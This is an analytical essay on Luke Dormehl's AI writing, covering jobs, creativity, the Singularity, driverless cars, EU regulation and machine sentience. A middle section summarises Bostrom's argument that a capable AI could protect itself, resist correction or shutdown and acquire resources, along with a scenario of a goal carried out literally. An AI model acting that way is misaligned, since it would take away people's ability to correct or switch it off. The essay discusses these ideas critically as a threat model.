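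Recent British experience mostly supports Dormehl. Deloitte's *Machines job destroyers or liberators* reports that 3.5 million jobs were lost between 2004 and 2024, including 600,000 in secretarial work, and 8.5 million were created. Total employment rose by 16%, and the new jobs were on average more skilled. But technology is not the only thing that affects the number of jobs, and capable chatbots existed for only the last two years of that period.

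Accounts from 2026 are less reassuring about what the work is like. The journalist Brian Merchant, who has interviewed hundreds of workers disrupted by AI, describes employers using it as leverage to make jobs less skilled and less secure. *A Luddite's Guide to the AI Economy* (Bateman and Merchant, 2026) compares this with the Industrial Revolution, the precedent optimists also like to use. English output grew for decades before most workers' wages rose much.

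Merchant interviewed people AI had already affected, so his interviews can't show whether it has reduced the total number of jobs. They do show that a net gain in employment could hide a great deal of harm. Dormehl gives no date for his claim, so almost no single year's figures could disprove it, which I see as a weakness of the forecast.

### Machine creativity

Dormehl's advice about work relies on human creativity, but in the next chapter he shows machines becoming creative too. He moves beyond the software he described in *The Formula*, which predicted which films would make money, to software that makes things itself.

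One researcher Dormehl interviewed had given a program all of the Beatles' music in no particular order. The program used only changes in musical style to work out the order in which the band had released its records. The Irish Catholic's reviewer adds that it could predict what a Beatles album from 2026 might sound like. Dormehl also reprints a short machine-written story about a bank robbery, which the reviewer thought was still a story, though no rival to *War and Peace*. The reviewer says the method is to find patterns in old work and combine them in new ways.

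Library Journal's review of the book gives a prominent place to evolutionary algorithms. An evolutionary algorithm generates many designs, tests them, keeps the best, alters and mixes those to make new ones, and repeats the process. Strategic Finance's *Getting Smarter* describes how the NASA engineer Jason Lohn used one to design a small antenna. After hundreds of rounds, it produced an antenna shaped like a bent paper clip, which worked better than Lohn had expected, though he couldn't explain why.

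The same article uses this case to illustrate the Lovelace Test, named after the 19th-century mathematician Ada Lovelace, who wrote that Charles Babbage's computing machine could not originate anything. A machine passes if it produces something original, it can do so again, and its maker can't explain how. The last condition seems a poor measure of creativity, because engineers often can't explain the output of a large neural network, and that doesn't make the output more creative.

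Dormehl's most interesting example is EVE, a "robot scientist" at the University of Manchester that searched for new drugs. It formed hypotheses, then designed and ran experiments to test them. Its creator, Ross King, told Dormehl that people would certainly call this creative if a human did it. In this case, taste is not the only check on the result, because an experiment can show that the hypothesis is wrong.

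Ten years later, the bank robbery story looks quaint. Anyone can get a longer and better one from a chatbot within seconds, and music generators make complete songs with vocals from a written description. General-purpose models also propose hypotheses and write the code to test them, without a robot built for the purpose. Dormehl was right to take machine creativity seriously when it had produced mostly curiosities.

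Dormehl was less alert to what AI would do to creative people. The Doubt the Experts reviewer, who found this chapter the most interesting in the book, predicted that talent would lose much of its status once machines made it common, and complained that Dormehl seemed oblivious to this. Dormehl does offer a partial reply, writing that after Watson's victory on *Jeopardy!*, "it's the human personalities we want to see". Chess supports his point, since people still follow human champions whom any good program could beat. But only a few players can make a living from that attention, and it does little to protect an illustrator whose clients never knew their name.

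### How reviewers received the book

Kurzweil was the most enthusiastic reviewer. He called Dormehl a rare lay person who understands the science, "and even the math", and said he had kept turning the pages although he had been present for much of the story. He had met Rosenblatt and known Minsky for 54 years, so he was well placed to judge the account of neural networks. But he was not a detached reader, since Dormehl discusses his predictions in the book and Kurzweil says Dormehl shares his optimism about work. The muddle over behaviourism also suggests his praise for the science was a little generous.

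Trade reviews were also favorable. Library Journal found the book clearly written and thought-provoking, and noted that Dormehl covers dangers such as a stock market crash caused by automated trading. Its audiobook reviewer, Eric Albright, still considered him "definitely an optimist". Kirkus gave the book a starred review and found Dormehl's case convincing but often disturbing. Booklist recommended the book as an easy introduction.

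The Irish Catholic called the book accessible and congenial, and gave more space than the other reviews to exploitation and to whether machines could learn moral rules. Even the critic at Doubt the Experts found it informative as a broad survey, but thought it did not go far into any of the issues. Dormehl had promised casual readers a place to start, and his history of neural networks was a good one. The chapter on jobs needed to be more than a starting point because he was asking readers to accept a forecast.

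## Dormehl on the Singularity, AI risk and regulation since 2016

Dormehl leaves the largest questions about AI to the last two chapters of *Thinking Machines*, where he asks whether machines could escape human control, whether people could copy their minds into computers, and whether a conscious machine would deserve rights. These questions all relate to the Singularity, a predicted point at which machine intelligence exceeds human intelligence and change becomes too fast to foresee. Most accounts of it begin with artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system able to do a wide range of intellectual tasks about as well as a person. In 2016 every AI system was narrow, meaning that it worked in only one domain, so a program that beat champions at Go could not translate text.

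### Risk, uploading and rights in "Thinking Machines"

Dormehl mostly reports this debate through other people, including Kurzweil and Elon Musk, as Cocking notes in a review of the book. Musk and the physicist Stephen Hawking had both warned that AI could endanger humanity. Hawking feared that a machine able to redesign itself would improve ever faster, while slow biological evolution held people back. Kurzweil accepts that AI could be dangerous but thinks people can manage it, as they have so far managed nuclear weapons.

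Some of the dangers in the book don't require a superhuman machine. Dormehl blames automated trading for a stock market crash, probably the "flash crash" of May 2010, when American share prices plunged and mostly recovered within about half an hour. Each program followed its own simple strategy, but together they produced a result nobody wanted. Library Journal's reviewer points out that such dangers multiply as people link more smart devices through the internet.

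Dormehl quotes the neuroscientist Ken Hayworth, who is certain that mind uploading is possible and wants people to work towards it. The Irish Catholic's reviewer writes that scientists would first have to understand fully how the brain works, which is still far off, then build a machine that simulates it, and finally transfer a particular person's mind. Even after a perfect transfer, if the original person were still alive, there would be two people with the same memories, and it is hard to see why the one with the body should feel saved from death by the other's existence.

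The enthusiasm here is Hayworth's, not Dormehl's. The Galway International Arts Festival advertised an undated talk in which Dormehl would look ahead to the day "when we will upload our brains to 'the cloud'", but festivals write such notices to attract audiences.

Kurzweil says that Dormehl also ends the book with conscious AIs that might demand or deserve human rights. The Irish Catholic's reviewer asks whether such machines would be people's servants or their equals, and whether one could refuse an order. These questions are harder to answer together. If a machine has interests of its own, people need a good reason to make it obey, but a machine that can refuse orders is what Musk and Hawking were worried about.

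Dormehl gives only a brief judgement of his own, calling speculation about where AGI might lead "interesting, but ultimately the stuff of science fiction for now". Readers disagreed about how fairly he treated the critics. Kirkus said he lets them speak, and one Goodreads reader thought he gave arguments on both sides, but another complained of lengthy praise followed by a tiny chapter on possible harms. They could both be right if he treated the critics fairly but too briefly.

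### A Singularity or a "Plurality"?

He was more forthcoming in his 2016 interview with Cocking for Irish Tech News. Cocking thought Kurzweil had moved the date of the Singularity from about 2025 to 2045. (Kurzweil had been giving 2045 since 2005.) Dormehl replied that, depending on the definition, he didn't expect it by either date, though he expected astonishing advances in the meantime.

Dormehl said some theorists were tempted to think that human-level intelligence would come from building a neural network as big as a brain, or from matching human performance in separate skills, such as facial recognition, and then combining them. He clearly doubted both. He also suspected that the Singularity would not be very singular but "more like a Plurality, really."

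Dormehl didn't explain the phrase. He may have meant that machines would overtake people at different tasks at different times, without one decisive moment. The economist Robin Hanson had made a fuller argument of this kind, which Brundage (2015) quotes in *Taking superintelligence seriously*, a review of the philosopher Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014). Hanson thinks "intelligence" is just a name for being good at many mental tasks by using many good mental tools. In his view, there is no single place to improve it, so one project is unlikely to get far ahead of everyone else.

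Dormehl was right about 2025. If he meant that progress would be uneven, he was right about that too. Chatbots that can draft a legal argument spread worldwide within a couple of years, while driverless taxis still run in only some cities.

However, AI research could be one of the tasks that machines master early. A system that is good at research can help its developers fix whatever it is bad at. Uneven abilities therefore don't rule out sudden change later.

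It is too early to judge his scepticism about 2045. Kurzweil's version of the Singularity requires much more than human-level machines, so Dormehl could be right even if AGI arrives well before 2045. But he said his answer depended on the definition and didn't give one, so his forecast is hard to test.

His reasons have held up less well than his dates. Developers later built far larger neural networks and trained them on enormous amounts of text, and a single network learned to translate, write programs and answer legal questions. This is fairly close to the first shortcut he doubted.

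He also told Cocking that general intelligence was not a goal shared across the field. That was true, but a few rich companies with that goal were enough to drive work on it.

Dormehl was more accurate about the pace of progress. The Jubilee Centre's *Thinking Critically About AI* quotes him on Moore's Law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years. He thought that even if this doubling stopped immediately, better software would bring years or even decades of further growth. The paper quotes him while arguing that many extreme predictions about AI would prove too ambitious if growth in computing power slowed. His point weakens that argument, because it means that AI can keep improving after chips stop improving.

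### Driverless cars

Cocking also asked about a recent Tesla crash. A driver in Florida had died in May 2016 when his car, running on Autopilot, hit a lorry crossing the road. Dormehl said that a self-driving car was bound to crash at some point. He had no doubt that, by the time such cars were mainstream, people would be much safer with a machine driving than with another person.

Autopilot only assisted the driver, who was supposed to stay alert, so the crash was poor evidence about cars that need no driver. People are bad at watching a machine for hours in case it makes a mistake. A driverless car avoids that problem but has to deal with everything by itself.

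The best data so far support Dormehl. In 2025, Kristofer Kusano and colleagues at Waymo, the driverless taxi company owned by Google's parent, published a study of 56.7 million miles driven with nobody at the wheel. Waymo's cars had 85% fewer crashes with suspected serious injuries than human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same areas.

Waymo was studying its own cars, in a handful of American cities and mostly away from fast motorways. The distance studied was also too short to show whether the cars cause fewer deaths. American roads have a little over one death per 100 million miles, so even with human drivers we would expect fewer than one death over that distance.

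Dormehl also made the forecast easier to get right by tying it to when driverless cars become mainstream. Regulators and insurers would probably stop that from happening if the cars were more dangerous than human drivers. He didn't say when they would become mainstream, which was the harder question, and ten years later people still do nearly all the driving.

### Augmenting people, replacing people and losing control

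At the end of the interview, Cocking asked whether Dormehl was hopeful about people's future relations with AI. Dormehl answered that machines were not yet equal to people, so it was more important to ask how people wanted AI to work for them now, "augmenting us or replacing us?" He thought the overwhelming majority of researchers wanted AI to lengthen lives, make people more creative and give them better jobs, and he agreed with them.

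He also said he had always tried to avoid techno-determinism, the view that technology drives history and people have little control over it. He thought AI would change the world, but that people would decide how to deploy it. The Spectator's *Dancing with robots* (2016) found a similar theme in the book, that people bring their own biases to the design and work of machines. This fits his argument in *The Formula* that algorithms are not neutral.

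Bostrom would order the questions differently. In *Superintelligence*, he argues that people must work out how to control machines before the machines surpass them, because there may be no second chance. Brundage explains the two ideas this argument depends on.

The first, which Bostrom calls the orthogonality thesis, is that almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any final goal, since intelligence is how well an agent achieves its goals. A machine as clever as Einstein could, without contradiction, have the sole goal of counting the blades of grass in a garden.

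The other idea, instrumental convergence, is that some intermediate aims are useful for nearly every final goal. The grass-counter can't finish if someone switches it off or changes its goal, and it can count faster with more computers. It therefore has reasons to protect itself, resist correction and acquire resources, even without any hostility towards people. Giving it a kinder goal may not help either. Bostrom's colleague Stuart Armstrong suggested that an AI instructed to keep people safe and happy might seal everyone in concrete coffins on heroin drips.

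How urgent this is depends partly on how fast a machine could improve. Bostrom treats the rate of improvement as the effort put into it divided by how hard further improvement is:

rate of improvement = effort ÷ difficulty

If people put in constant effort and the difficulty of improvement stays the same, the machine improves by the same amount each year. But if the machine takes over the research, effort grows with its intelligence, so each improvement speeds up the next and growth becomes exponential. If the difficulty rises as fast as the effort, growth is steady again.

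Two of the objections Brundage reports concern the terms of this equation. Katja Grace, a researcher who studies AI forecasts, found surprisingly little evidence that putting more money into a technology reliably speeds it up. Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, suggested that research might stall as problems became exponentially more complex. Bengio has since become one of the most prominent scientists warning about AI. Neither objection shows that an explosion is impossible, and Bostrom didn't rule out a slow takeoff.

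Dormehl's answer to Cocking is weakest where it relies on the word "yet". If it takes decades to learn how to control a very capable machine, people have to start decades before it exists. Brundage complained in 2015 that many newspaper columns missed this point when they dismissed the danger by listing what AI still couldn't do. Researchers' good intentions don't solve the problem either, because the danger Bostrom describes is a machine that does what its makers asked for and not what they wanted. AI's deployment will depend on people only as long as they can still correct it or switch it off, and Dormehl takes that control for granted, while Bostrom thinks people still have to secure it.

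Dormehl has a good reply, which starts from a point Brundage makes at the end of the review. AI already affects billions of people, so it may be worth governing more democratically whether or not superintelligence ever arrives. One could add that the choice between augmenting and replacing people is partly a choice about control. If a hospital uses a program to advise its doctors rather than replace them, the doctors can notice mistakes and keep treating patients if the program has to be turned off. The laws and inspectors a country sets up for ordinary AI could also be useful later, when the systems are more dangerous.

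This reply makes Dormehl's question about augmentation more important than it first appears. Employers may replace people because it is cheaper, whatever researchers intended. A doctor who approves a program's advice without being able to check it isn't really supervising the program. Dormehl was right to want an answer, but he shouldn't have treated his question as a reason to put off Bostrom's, which is no less important than before.

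### The SHERPA project

Bostrom was weaker on what governments should do. He recommends, for instance, that society slow down dangerous technologies and speed up protective ones. Brundage found this hard to disagree with, but noted that Bostrom says little about which technologies these are or how to slow them down or speed them up. Dormehl had told Cocking that people had often "woefully ignored" the ethics and law of AI, though he thought this was starting to change. In 2018 he took a small part in a European attempt to address these issues.

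SHERPA was an EU-funded project on "smart information systems", its term for AI combined with the analysis of very large data sets. According to CORDIS's *When AI, big data, ethics and human rights converge*, 11 organisations from six countries launched the project in Brussels on 2 and 3 May 2018. On the second day, Dormehl spoke at a workshop for 27 people at the city's press club. The other speakers included a technologist from France's data protection authority and the philosopher Philip Brey.

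The workshop's main messages were to make systems fair, not to delegate to them blindly, and to work more closely with technologists. Participants also thought the EU could lead the world in regulation. The warning about blind delegation sounds a lot like *The Formula*. But CORDIS doesn't record what Dormehl said, and probably everyone in the room agreed with that warning.

Dormehl also joined SHERPA's stakeholder board, a group of 30 experts from 13 countries that SHERPA said it needed because every project has blind spots. Its members included an ethicist from Google and a member of the European Parliament. His entry on SHERPA's page for the board lists his interests as algorithmic bias, surveillance and large-scale data collection. It doesn't mention superintelligence or the Singularity, which is consistent with what he told Cocking two years earlier.

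The board's job was to comment on all the project's work. CORDIS lists plans for case studies, interviews, a large online survey, a workbook on responsible development, and options for regulation, including terms of reference for a regulator. No public record shows which of these Dormehl influenced, if any.

Dormehl's biography at Worth mentions a "five-year EU project" on the legislation and regulation of smart technologies, but doesn't name it. The subject fits SHERPA, but SHERPA ran only from 2018 to 2021, so either the biography gives the wrong length or Dormehl took part in another project.

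### Later writing on machine minds

Dormehl wrote at least two more articles on these questions for Digital Trends in 2022, although the newest pieces on his profile there are from 2021. In June 2022, Google engineer Blake Lemoine said that the company's chatbot LaMDA was sentient, and Google put him on leave. Dormehl responded with *How will we know when an AI actually becomes sentient?*, for which he interviewed Lemoine.

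In the article, Dormehl separates sentience, the capacity to have feelings and sensations, from intelligence, and points out that an earthworm may be sentient without being very intelligent. Nobody can measure sentience directly, so researchers rely on behaviour. One test for animals is whether they recognise themselves in a mirror. But in the late 1940s the neuroscientist William Grey Walter built small wheeled robots that steered by light, and when one passed a mirror it reacted to the reflection of its own lamp. Walter wrote that in an animal this might count as evidence of some self-awareness, though he didn't claim his robots were sentient.

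LaMDA's remarks about its feelings raise the same difficulty, because a program trained on human writing can produce such remarks whether or not it feels anything. George Zarkadakis, a writer with a doctorate in AI, told Dormehl that Lemoine had fallen for the "ELIZA effect", named after a very simple 1960s chatbot that some users took for a good psychotherapist. The effect explains why people might believe a machine is sentient when it isn't, but it doesn't show that no machine could be sentient.

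Dormehl himself thinks no test of machine sentience will ever satisfy everyone, partly because a machine's sentience might be quite unlike a person's. If he is right, this matters for the question of rights at the end of *Thinking Machines*, because governments will have to decide how to treat such machines without knowing whether they feel anything. He doesn't say how. He also writes of what will happen "when" a sentient superintelligent AI arrives, whereas in 2016 he called such speculation science fiction for now. He may have changed his mind, but the only evidence is that one word, and he gives no date or argument.

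Three months later, in *Why AI will never rule the world*, Dormehl (2022) interviewed Jobst Landgrebe, who runs an AI company, and the philosopher Barry Smith. Both thought the Singularity would never arrive, and the "never" in the headline is theirs. They argue that every AI system is mathematical and that nobody can model intelligence, consciousness or will mathematically, so machines can't have them.

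Their argument assumes that people must be able to write down how intelligence works before they can build it. Developers build neural networks without doing this, because the networks learn connection strengths that nobody chose or fully understands. Landgrebe recalled telling customers who wanted chatbots that chatbots wouldn't work. OpenAI released ChatGPT about two months after the interview appeared.

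Smith answered Bostrom that a machine without a will can't have an evil will, so the only thing to fear is the people who use it. But Bostrom's grass-counter isn't evil, and the only will it needs is the ability to choose actions that serve its goal. A chess program has that ability and beats its opponents, though it has no will in Smith's sense.

Dormehl asked whether a sufficiently detailed copy of the brain would be intelligent, which was a good question. But he didn't ask how their view fitted the language model GPT-3, which he had mentioned in his introduction.

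Simon & Schuster lists the anthology *Robots & Artificial Intelligence Short Stories* under Dormehl's name without stating his role. The book belongs to a Flame Tree Publishing series that mixes classic and modern fiction, and he more likely introduced it than wrote the stories. Nothing by Dormehl on AI risk from 2025 or 2026 has turned up, so it isn't clear whether the chatbots released since those two articles have changed his mind about the Singularity.
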